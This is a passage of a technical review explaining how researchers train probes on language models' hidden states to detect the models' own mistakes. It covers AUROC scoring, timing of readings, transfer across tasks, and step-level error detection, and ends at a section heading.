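# Internal representations of self-generated errors in language models

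## What an internal error signal is and why it would matter

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, and it writes false statements in much the same fluent style as true ones. An internal error signal is information in the numbers the network computes as it writes that predicts that its output is wrong or is about to be. Researchers look for such signals with small classifiers called probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. That paper deals with linguistic properties, but researchers looking for an error signal train the probe to predict whether the model has made a mistake.

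An internal error signal would matter partly for practical reasons. People who rely on a model rarely have an answer key, and if they ask the model how sure it is, its reply may also be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts studying a network's internal workings with behavioural evaluation, which looks only at outputs. An error signal would provide internal evidence of a mistake even when the output looks fine.

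### A wrong sum

Suppose someone types "467+385=" and the model outputs "842", with a statement that the answer is certain. The correct sum is 852. The model dropped a carry, but its text gives no sign of the error. A probe that reads the model's internal state estimates a 0.83 probability that the answer is wrong. This example is invented, but its design follows *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), which gave a small model three-digit additions and examined its internal state at the equals sign.

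To produce the 0.83, the model first splits the text into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. If it splits numbers into digits, as some models do, the prompt has eight tokens. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, partly by using the lists of earlier tokens, an operation called attention. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. It is also called the residual stream, because layers add to the running total instead of replacing it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models examined in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token, then picks a token.

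A linear probe takes one of these hidden states, h, and computes

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with a hidden state of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −0.9, w·h is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.6, and the sigmoid of 1.6 is about 0.83.

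To find w and b, a researcher runs the model on several hundred sums, marks the answers against a key, and saves the hidden state from the same layer and the same token each time. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b until wrong answers tend to get high scores and right answers low ones. This does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early proposal for such probes, emphasizes that they measure how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer and do not affect the model's training. The probe is then judged by how well it scores answers to sums that were not used in the fitting.

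Researchers prefer a linear probe, even though a more powerful classifier would often score higher, because a flexible classifier could find the error through its own computation. It could recover 467 and 385 from the hidden state, add them and compare the sum with the model's answer. Its success would then not show that the model itself had registered the error. Sun and colleagues raise this concern about their own probes. A linear probe is much less able to do such computation, though it can do some.

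Even a very good linear probe shows only that information about errors is present in the hidden state. The model may not use it, just as a tree doesn't use the information about old droughts in its rings. Finding out whether a model uses its error signal requires experiments that change the hidden state and measure the effect.

### Scoring the probe

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose the model attempts five sums. It gets two wrong, which the probe scores 0.83 and 0.35, and three right, which the probe scores 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. 0.83 is higher than all three scores for right answers, and 0.35 is higher only than 0.10, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A tie would count as half a pair.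 *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the same calculation as C/P, where C is the number of correctly ordered pairs and P is the total number of pairs. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.67, although the probe would then put the chance of error in "842" at about 0.42. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual error rates. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that score near 0.8 are wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls these two qualities metacognitive sensitivity (the ranking) and metacognitive calibration, and stresses that a probe can have either without the other. A probe that gave all five sums a score of 0.4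 would be perfectly calibrated, since two in five are wrong, but useless for finding the errors, since all six pairs would be tied and the AUROC would be 0.5.

A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging answers, which an AUROC does not provide. The threshold determines which mistakes the monitor makes. At 0.5, it catches one of the two errors and raises a false alarm on one of the three right answers. At 0.3, it catches both errors but also flags two right answers. By default, Goel and colleagues pick the threshold that maximises the share of true cases caught minus the share of false alarms. For the five sums, this rule gives a threshold between 0.60 and 0.83, where the monitor catches one error and raises no false alarms. Someone who considers missed errors much worse than false alarms would choose a lower threshold.

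### When to take the reading

The probe in the example reads the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model has written any of its answer. Because attention runs only backwards, that state depends only on the question. If the model picks its tokens with some randomness, it may write 842 on one attempt and 852 on the next, but the hidden state at "=" is identical both times. (If the model writes digit by digit, the state that produces the second digit is also identical, since both answers begin with 8.) The probe's score can therefore predict how likely the model is to get the sum wrong, but it cannot distinguish a wrong attempt from a correct one at the same sum.

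Many models write out a reasoning trace, the working they produce on the way to an answer, and researchers can apply a probe after each step. By then the trace may already contain a specific error, such as a dropped carry in step two. But the model may correct that error in step four and still reach the right answer. Whether a step is wrong and whether the final answer will be wrong are therefore different targets, and a probe trained to predict one may not predict the other well.

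In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measure the model's hidden state at the newline directly after the answer. That state can draw on the question and the complete answer, but not on any later request to check it. At this point, 842 and 852 do produce different hidden states. The nearest human parallel is the sense of having just pressed the wrong key. People are often aware of a mistake before anyone tells them, as Yeung and Summerfield (2012) point out in *Metacognition in human decision-making*.

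The last stage is when the model receives external feedback on what it did. This applies mainly to agents, which are language models that act in steps, call tools such as a web search or a test suite, and see the results. A hidden state that follows a failed test may well predict failure, but perhaps only because the log contains the word "failed". Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguishes faults that return an explicit error message from faults that return a wrong value in the expected format. A signal after the second kind would be stronger evidence that the model detects the error itself, because there is no error message to pick up. Research on people also distinguishes errors from feedback about them, and *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* lists a separate brain response to each, the error-related negativity and the feedback-related negativity.

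### Wrong by what standard, and whose mistake

An output's external correctness is whether it meets a standard outside the model, such as an answer key or a test suite. The model's self-judgement is its reply when asked whether the output is right. If the model gives the wrong answer 842 to an arithmetic problem, it may still reply "yes", so its self-judgement can be mistaken too. A researcher can train a probe on either label. A probe trained on the answer key should give 842 a high error score. One trained to predict the model's verdict should give it a low score, because the model is about to endorse the answer. Both probes would be working correctly. Kumaran and colleagues keep the two labels separate and predict the model's yes-or-no verdict as its own target. A misprint in the answer key would change an output's external correctness without changing anything inside the model.

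Two other quantities are closely related to self-judgement. Verbal confidence is the rating a model states when asked how sure it is. The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to its tokens as it wrote them. Kumaran and colleagues argue that log-probability alone could not support error detection in a model that always writes its most probable token, because even a low log-probability still ranks the chosen answer first. To conclude that its answer was wrong, the model would need a partly independent evaluation that can favour another answer, which is one reason to look for an error signal in the hidden states.

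It also matters whether the model made the error itself. Goel and colleagues replace an earlier step in a calculation with a wrong one, so that they can compare two contexts that differ only in the planted value. This is an excellent control, but the model did not make the mistake. A model that adds well will have little trouble detecting the error in "467+385=842" when the line appears in its context, because its own addition gives 852. Its own mistakes occur where its addition fails, and whatever caused the failure may cause it again when the model checks its work. Success at detecting planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect its own.

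### Outcome-monitoring

An error signal would matter more if it were part of a feedback loop that adjusts behaviour. *Cognitive Control* (Badre, 2024), a review of how people keep their behaviour in line with their goals, describes a closed loop in which feedback about results adjusts what a person does next. It uses "outcome monitoring" to mean tracking anticipated and realised outcomes. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) had already described machines and animals whose behaviour depends on the "margin of error" between their current position and a goal. A target-seeking torpedo uses this error to correct its course, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike ends before any feedback from the frog could alter it.

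Put together, these accounts give outcome-monitoring four parts:

1. An aim: some state of affairs the system is working towards.
2. A registered result: the system takes in how things actually turned out.
3. A comparison between the result and the aim.
4. A use of the difference: what the system does next depends on it.

A coding agent trying to make a failing test pass edits a file, runs the test and gets back "1 failed". If it monitors outcomes, it holds the passing test as its aim, registers the failure, represents the gap between them, and chooses its next edit because of that gap. A probe with a good AUROC establishes much less, because it might be detecting a represented gap that plays no part in choosing the next edit. Psychologists make the same distinction. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring from control, and *Measuring Progress Toward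 AGI* (2026) lists noticing an error and correcting it as distinct abilities. An outcome can also be bad without any slip by the agent. It may make exactly the edit it intended and still fail the test because the bug was elsewhere.

An agent's behavior alone isn't enough to show that it has an internal error signal. Suppose that after "1 failed" it writes "Wait, let me try another way" and edits the file again. All four parts seem to be at work, but a model trained on thousands of transcripts in which a retry follows a failure could have learned only to write "wait" and try again after seeing "failed". That rule requires no aim and no comparison. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines where models get the word "wait" and notes that researchers dispute what such markers mean.

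A better test would keep the result the same and change the aim. Programmers sometimes want a test to fail so that they can reproduce a bug, and then "1 failed" means they have succeeded. An agent that simply retries after every failure would keep going, while an agent that compares results with aims would stop. This helps distinguish the two, but the training data may also have included bug reproductions, so stopping could be another habit. Researchers who study animal and human learning have worked on this problem for decades. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it responds to changes in what it causes and in the value of those consequences, and notes that showing an action to be a habit is not straightforward. A common method is to make the reward less attractive and see whether the behaviour persists. If the reward has not really lost its appeal, people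 who still want it will be misclassified as acting out of habit, a problem that Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe in *The evaluation of devaluation*.

Behaviour can also make a model seem to have missed an error that it registered. An agent may repeat a call that has just failed even if it registered the failure. Gumaan (2026) explains in *Feedback That Backfires* that recording a failed call in the context gives the model both evidence of the failure and the exact wording of the call, which it may then copy. Kraishan similarly criticises benchmarks for scoring a run as failed whether the agent never saw the problem or saw it and found no way round it.

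There is reason to want a measure of error detection that does not rely on the model's behaviour. Its importance goes beyond catching bad sums, since one argument about advanced AI holds that long tasks require something like wanting. Two questions decide whether hidden states can supply such a measure. The first is whether a probe trained on hidden states can predict the model's own errors on tasks it has not seen. The second is whether the probe detects that this attempt has fallen short, or only something that tends to accompany errors, such as a hard task, an odd-looking text or the verdict the model would give if asked. For example, 467+385 has two carries, so a probe that had learned only to count carries might output 0.83 whether the model went on to write 842 or the correct answer, 852.

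## Probes that predict whether an answer is wrong

Probes can predict wrong answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, usually well when the test questions resemble the training questions. The meaning of a good score depends a lot on whether the probe reads the end of the question, where it can only forecast a mistake, or the answer itself.

### Early classifiers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model one of its own answers and recorded the probability it gave to the answer being true. They also trained models further to predict, from the question alone, whether the models would answer correctly. After training on trivia, these predictions partly carried over to arithmetic and code but were poorly calibrated. They noted that a model might be learning how hard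 questions are in general instead of which ones it can answer. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network that read one layer of OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b and was trained on five topics, then tested on a sixth. The statements in this test came from a dataset, so the false ones were not the model's own mistakes. Azaria and Mitchell also covered statements that the model generated, which are more relevant here.

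### Reading at the answer itself

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that earlier probes had often used the wrong token. Most earlier work used the last token of the response or of the question, rather than the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that would change whether the answer is right if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The study used free-form answers from Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each with and without instruction tuning, on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and sentiment analysis.

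The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-trained models. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. A token score (or logit) is the raw number that the model converts into a token's probability.

| Signal | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
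| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer has the best score in every column, but its lead varies widely. On Winobias, the token scores are not much better than chance, while the probe scores above 0.9. On trivia with Llama, the token scores reach 0.79 and the probe adds only 0.04, so most of the probe's performance is available without looking inside the model.

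Orgad and colleagues trained probes at each position and found that the signal is strong right after the question, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer, and rises again less strongly towards the end. The exact answer probably helps because a hidden state mostly serves to predict what comes next. At "Hartford", the model has just combined the question with a specific answer. A few words later it is completing a phrase about an iconic city, and information about whether Hartford was right may be weaker or stored elsewhere.

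The method requires first locating the answer in the text, which Orgad and colleagues did with a language model. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) proposes learning which tokens to use while training the detector.

For TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions into categories by how the answers varied. They then trained probes to predict the category from a single answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Across the four models, the probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Widely varying answers suggest that the model is unsure, and this uncertainty is apparently easier to read from a hidden state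 than a stable false belief is.

The probe responds to the particular answer, not just to how hard the question is. Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of the 30 answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty could not help it. With Mistral-7b-instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories, including questions that the model mostly got wrong. Those categories had plenty of room for improvement, but a majority vote could not have achieved it, because the most common answer was wrong. The probe may still respond to "Hartford" in the same way whoever wrote it.

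### The true sum and the wrong answer in one hidden state

It is easier to see what a probe has found in arithmetic than in trivia, because a researcher can look for the right answer and the model's answer separately. Sun and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B, reading the hidden state at the equals sign of sums such as "327+471=".

The model got 3,329 of these 319,972 sums wrong, and all but one of those errors had the wrong hundreds digit. The probes therefore deal only with the first digit of the answer. The invented answer 842 from the previous section would count as correct, since the right answer, 852, also begins with 8. Sun and colleagues assembled 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained probes on 70% of them at each of the model's 26 layers.

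They first trained probes to recover the digit that the model was about to write, and accuracy reached about 92% in the last few layers. They then trained the same kinds of probe to recover the first digit of the true sum, and accuracy again exceeded 90%. The model got about half the answers wrong, so a probe that detected only the model's output would have been right about the true sum about half the time. The hidden state therefore contains information about the correct digit even when the model writes a different one.

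A probe that placed the digits in order along a line failed at both tasks. The digits seem to lie around a circle, with 9 next to 0. Sun and colleagues built a circular probe that uses two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, to place the hidden state h on a plane, and converts its angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ/2π

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. The probe converts this angle to a digit, so half a turn gives 5 and nine tenths of a turn gives 9. This small probe did about as well as a neural network with 512 hidden units.

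The simplest error detector uses one circular probe to predict the digit the model outputs and another to predict the true digit, and flags an error when the two predictions differ. Other detectors learn to predict errors directly. In the later layers, most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for always guessing the same label.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes at layer 5 could already read the digits of both input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe able to add should have succeeded there. But the true sum became readable only in much deeper layers. The researchers cautiously conclude that the probes clean up partial and noisy information about the sum that the model has computed. This is good evidence that the model gets part of the way to the right answer and then writes a wrong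 one. It doesn't show that the model detects the conflict, because the two-probe detector makes the comparison outside the model.

Sun and colleagues then used GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. They kept the problems that require only addition, inserted new three-digit numbers, and had the model write each step as an equation. On the resulting 685 steps, detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the word problems. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for chance. Results for a second model, Phi-3, were similar on bare sums and on structured steps.

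They then used a detector to decide which steps the model should redo. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they inserted a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model recalculate. The best wording fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and damaged none of the correct ones. Telling the model that the step was definitely wrong fixed fewer. Even when warned right after a mistake, the model usually failed to produce the correct sum, although its hidden states often contained information about that sum.

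The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where only about 6% of the model's well-formed steps are wrong. In the test set, roughly half the steps were right, and the detector's 22 false alarms were about 6% of those. At that rate, it would raise around 60 false alarms in 1,000 ordinary steps, which would contain only about 60 errors.

### Forecasts made before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is very simple. They average the hidden states for questions that the model gets right, average those for questions it gets wrong, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction w. A new question's score is how far its hidden state h lies along this direction:

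score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored 0.73 to 0.83 on other TriviaQA questions, but a classifier given only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text did better for five of the six models. The probes had the advantage on new kinds of question, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city belongs to, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, where the text classifier was near or below chance. The models' stated confidence was usually a worse predictor than the probes, though Llama 3.3 70B's was better on arithmetic (0.91 against 0.84).

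On GSM8K, the trivia direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60, close to chance, and more training data did not help. Directions generally worked reasonably well on the dataset they were trained on, including GSM8K, so the hidden states do contain information relevant to these word problems, but the direction that separates easy trivia from hard trivia captures little of it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about quantities involve different internal checks. A simpler possibility is that the trivia direction measures how familiar a subject is, which is a poor predictor of whether a model will get a multi-step calculation right.

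Their examples fit the second reading. When they asked Mistral 7B for the birth years of notable people, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" tended to have very low scores. A signal like this is useful for deciding when to look something up. But a person who is asked when an obscure politician was born can also predict that they will probably get it wrong, and they need only a sense of how such questions usually go. To realise after answering "1948" that it was a mistake, they have to assess the answer they gave.

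Sun and colleagues' detectors also use activations from before the first digit appears, so in timing they are forecasts. But the two-probe version finds a mismatch between the digit the model is about to write and the correct one, which comes closer to detecting an error than recognising a difficult sum would.

Probes can also predict errors in code before the model writes it. In a 2026 experiment, a linear probe on the last prompt token of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct on 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. When the linear effect of length was removed from each hidden-state dimension, the probe still reached 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result, but the probe could be detecting any of the many other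 things that make a task hard.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states can predict correctness on logic problems before the model states an answer. Its models pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Adding hidden states to a baseline that used only log-probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153. The gain fell to only about 0.05 when the baseline also controlled for six facts about the question, such as prompt length and the depth of the required proof. That smaller gain remained after the baseline received the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so it seems to come from what happened while the model was writing. However, the interval around it runs from 0.008 to 0.089, so it could be very small.

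### How well probes transfer to other tasks

If a model has a general error signal, a probe trained on one kind of mistake should also detect others. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of their ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but few were much higher than those of their best method based on token scores. These results are therefore weak evidence for a shared signal, since in most cases the model's output probabilities already provided the same information.

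Their scoring was also generous. If a transferred probe tended to rank answers in the wrong order, they flipped its score, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. This allowed for cases where the signal the probe had learned was reversed in the new dataset, but someone using the probe as a monitor would have no way of knowing to reverse its scores.

The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills, with probes transferring among datasets that depend on recalling facts and among those that depend on common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truthfulness instead of a universal one. That fits the trivia direction's failure on GSM8K and also Sun and colleagues' successful transfer, since adding two numbers takes the same skill within a word problem as it does alone. But poor transfer doesn't prove that no common signal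 exists. A probe trained on trivia uses whatever separates right from wrong answers in trivia, and if the familiarity of the subject does this well, training does little to favour a weaker but more general signal.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) ran a narrower test that kept the skill the same and changed the setting. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each problem and ran test suites to see which worked. They then showed each program to the model that wrote it, asked whether it was correct, and read the model's hidden state just before it answered yes or no. The baseline was the probability the model gave to "yes", which requires no training.

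When training and test problems both came from LiveCodeBench, the probe scored 0.844 for Qwen3-Coder and the baseline scored 0.815. Campos and colleagues then tested the same probe on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks that call software libraries. Its score fell to 0.656, against 0.650 for the baseline. Even a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 there, so the drop overstates how poorly the first probe transferred. A probe trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench scored 0.697, clearly below the baseline's 0.815.

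They also changed the programming language while keeping the same pool of problems, with no problem appearing in both the training and test sets. The average for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.878 to 0.790, still somewhat above the baseline's 0.755. For gpt-oss it fell from 0.859 to 0.693, no better than the baseline. After either change, the trained probe had little or no advantage over the model's own yes-or-no probability.

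Campos and colleagues attribute much of the transfer that did occur to recognizing hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any code existed, scored 0.891 when trained and tested on the same language, almost matching a probe at the end of the finished program (0.895). But the prompt probe could barely separate working from failing programs for the same problem (0.514).

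Other probes were trained to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right, rather than whether the program worked. When the benchmark changed from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, the standard probe's score fell from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss. Using these probes to decide when to trust a model's review of its own code would therefore require new labelled examples for each new kind of task.

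### Errors that the model repeats every time

Many methods for finding errors rely on inconsistency. If a model gives five different answers to the same question, most of them must be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again, which they call self-consistent errors. They recorded the model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more with some randomness, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

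For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each test set contained correct answers and only one kind of error, either inconsistent or self-consistent. Measuring the spread of sampled answers gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a probe on the last token of the answer scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. When trained on the other dataset, it scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

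These results help separate error signals from ordinary uncertainty. If the probes only measured how unsure the model was, they should have failed along with the sampling method, because the model gives the same answer every time. The probes got worse but stayed well above chance. Some of their remaining performance could come from the question, for instance if misconceptions are more common in certain subjects.

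Tan and colleagues improved detection by using a second model. They fed the first model's answer to a verifier model, trained another probe on the verifier's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier's probe

The weight λ is the value that performs best on validation data. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, using Llama3.1-70B as the verifier raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.85 to 0.93. The method works because different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

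The comparison of verifiers casts doubt on the idea of a private error signal. On science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states scored 0.825 for that model's self-consistent errors. A probe on a model less than half the size, reading the same answers, scored 0.813. When the verifier was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was λ = 1, which means the combined score did not use the first model's hidden states. If the probe depended on special access to how the model reached its answer, a probe on another model should have been at a disadvantage. Here, much of the useful information was available to any capable model that read the question and the answer.

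### Reading the whole response

All of these probes read a single hidden state at a time. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, argue that this misses information spread across the response. Their method, Gnosis, leaves the language model unchanged. It takes the last layer's hidden states for every token and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It compresses both to a fixed size, so that long responses take no more compute to process. A network with about 5 million parameters then turns them into a probability that the answer is correct.

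They trained one such network for each of five models, using about 14,000 competition-style mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. On Qwen3 1.7B they compared it with a probe that read only the final answer token:

| Test | Final-token probe | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Gnosis also beat two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which other groups had trained to score responses, on mathematics for most of the models tested. However, on gpt-oss-20b's mathematics answers, Gnosis scored 0.85, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 0.92. Gnosis also had an advantage over the outside judges because it was trained on thousands of labelled responses from the model it was assessing.

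Gnosis is clearly a better practical monitor than a single-token probe, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about the model. It is a flexible classifier with access to the complete working, so it could learn that certain patterns of hesitation or repetition tend to precede wrong answers, and a careful reader of the text might find the same patterns. A network trained on Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.93 on mathematics by the related 4B model, compared with 0.96 for the network trained on the 4B model itself. Ghasemabadi and Niu take this as a sign that errors leave a similar internal trace in models of different sizes. But the related models also write in a similar style, and the transfer works less well between models that write differently.

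Gnosis can also score unfinished responses. Given the first 40% of a mathematics solution, it performed as well as the final-token probe and a reward model did with the whole solution. An operator could use this to stop a failing attempt early. But a low early score might mean that the model has already made a mistake, or only that it usually fails that problem. Telling these apart requires labels for the individual steps, not just for the final answer.

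## Probes that look for the wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Labels for individual steps are hard to get because people who mark long solutions can disagree about which line is wrong. The cleanest labels come from artificial problems, where the program that generates the problem can also check every line of the solution.

### Problems with a checkable answer at every step

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on only generated problems of this kind and their correct solutions. The models had roughly the design of GPT-2, with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

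Each problem states relations between made-up quantities, in shuffled order. In one example, each Dance Studio has 17 School Daypacks, each Film Studio has 13 Messenger Backpacks, and the number of Film Studios at Central High is the sum of the two. The arithmetic stays easy because numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 gives 7. Each sentence of a solution calculates one quantity, in the form "Define Central High's Film Studio as B; so B = ...".

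The most common mistake is to start a sentence too soon. If the model writes "Define Central High's Film Studio as" before it has worked out the daypacks, it can't delete those words, and the solution goes wrong. Two of the six probes in the study bear on this mistake:

- can_next(A) is true if the model has already computed everything that quantity A depends on.
- nece_next(A) is true if, in addition, the final answer depends on A.

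The values of can_next and nece_next can differ. In the example, the number of film studios at Riverview High becomes computable shortly before the end, but the question is about Central High, so at that point can_next is true for the Riverview quantity and nece_next is false.

The quantities change from problem to problem, so an ordinary linear probe can't be directed at a particular one. Ye and colleagues therefore cut the solution off at the end of a sentence, added the name of a quantity A between two markers, and read the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker. They trained a linear classifier on that state, along with a very small adjustment to the model's input layer, and kept the rest of the model frozen. The same procedure generally scored much lower on a randomly initialised network, so most of the information must come from what the model learned in training.

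Both probes were about 99% accurate over all quantities, but much less accurate on the model's own mistakes. For each failed solution, Ye and colleagues checked whether the probe correctly output "false" for the first quantity that the model had wrongly started on. Depending on the problem set, can_next did so for 57% to 77% of these quantities and nece_next for only 40% to 61%. The 99% figure comes mostly from cases that the model handles well, so it is a poor measure of error detection.

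Ye and colleagues at first emphasised the misses in these results. When the probe reads "ready" for a quantity that isn't ready, the hidden state contains the same mistake as the text, so the fault lies in how the model tracks quantities internally rather than in an unlucky choice of word. In a follow-up with the same main title, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) emphasised the hits, reporting a rate of about 60% and describing the model as often "regretful" once it has named a wrong quantity. Only the hits count as an error signal, so a monitor using this probe would miss the other 40% of cases.

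They also offer an explanation of why a model would write something that its own hidden state marks as wrong. Before the name appears, the model has to choose among many quantities; afterwards, attention can concentrate on one quantity and what it depends on. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that the hidden state is most informative at the answer itself. However, in the original measurements the probing procedure supplied the name at the end of the previous sentence, so they don't directly show the hidden state changing when the model commits to a quantity.

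### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues ran the can_next probe after each sentence. If the probe indicated a mistake, they deleted the sentence and had the model sample another, up to ten times per solution. On one set of problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector, which used the true dependencies, gave a much larger gain.

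Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the last 1% of detector accuracy. So small a gap may matter so much because can_next missed about 30% of the model's first mistakes on a comparable set of problems, and each new sample gives the model another chance to make a mistake that the probe misses.

They then trained new models on text that contained mistakes. Each sentence in a training solution had a set chance of beginning with a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. With the same total amount of training text, accuracy on those problems rose from 78% to as much as 95%. The best results came when the chance of a mistake was one in two.

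Such training mostly didn't teach the model to make mistakes. When one step in five of the training data had a false start, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding mistakes instead of correcting them, because the false starts also give the model extra practice at recognising what isn't ready.

The skill was hard to add later. When Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the same corrected mistakes, accuracy did not improve significantly, though retraining all the weights on a large amount of such text did work. Detection needed only a classifier and a tiny adjustment to the input layer. A model can therefore contain a usable error signal, and so may already make the comparison that outcome-monitoring requires, without having learned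 to respond to the difference.

This evidence is unusually clean, but it covers only one kind of mistake in one kind of problem. Models in ordinary use also misread questions, make arithmetic errors and choose bad methods. No program can check each line of what they write.

### Intermediate answers in natural traces

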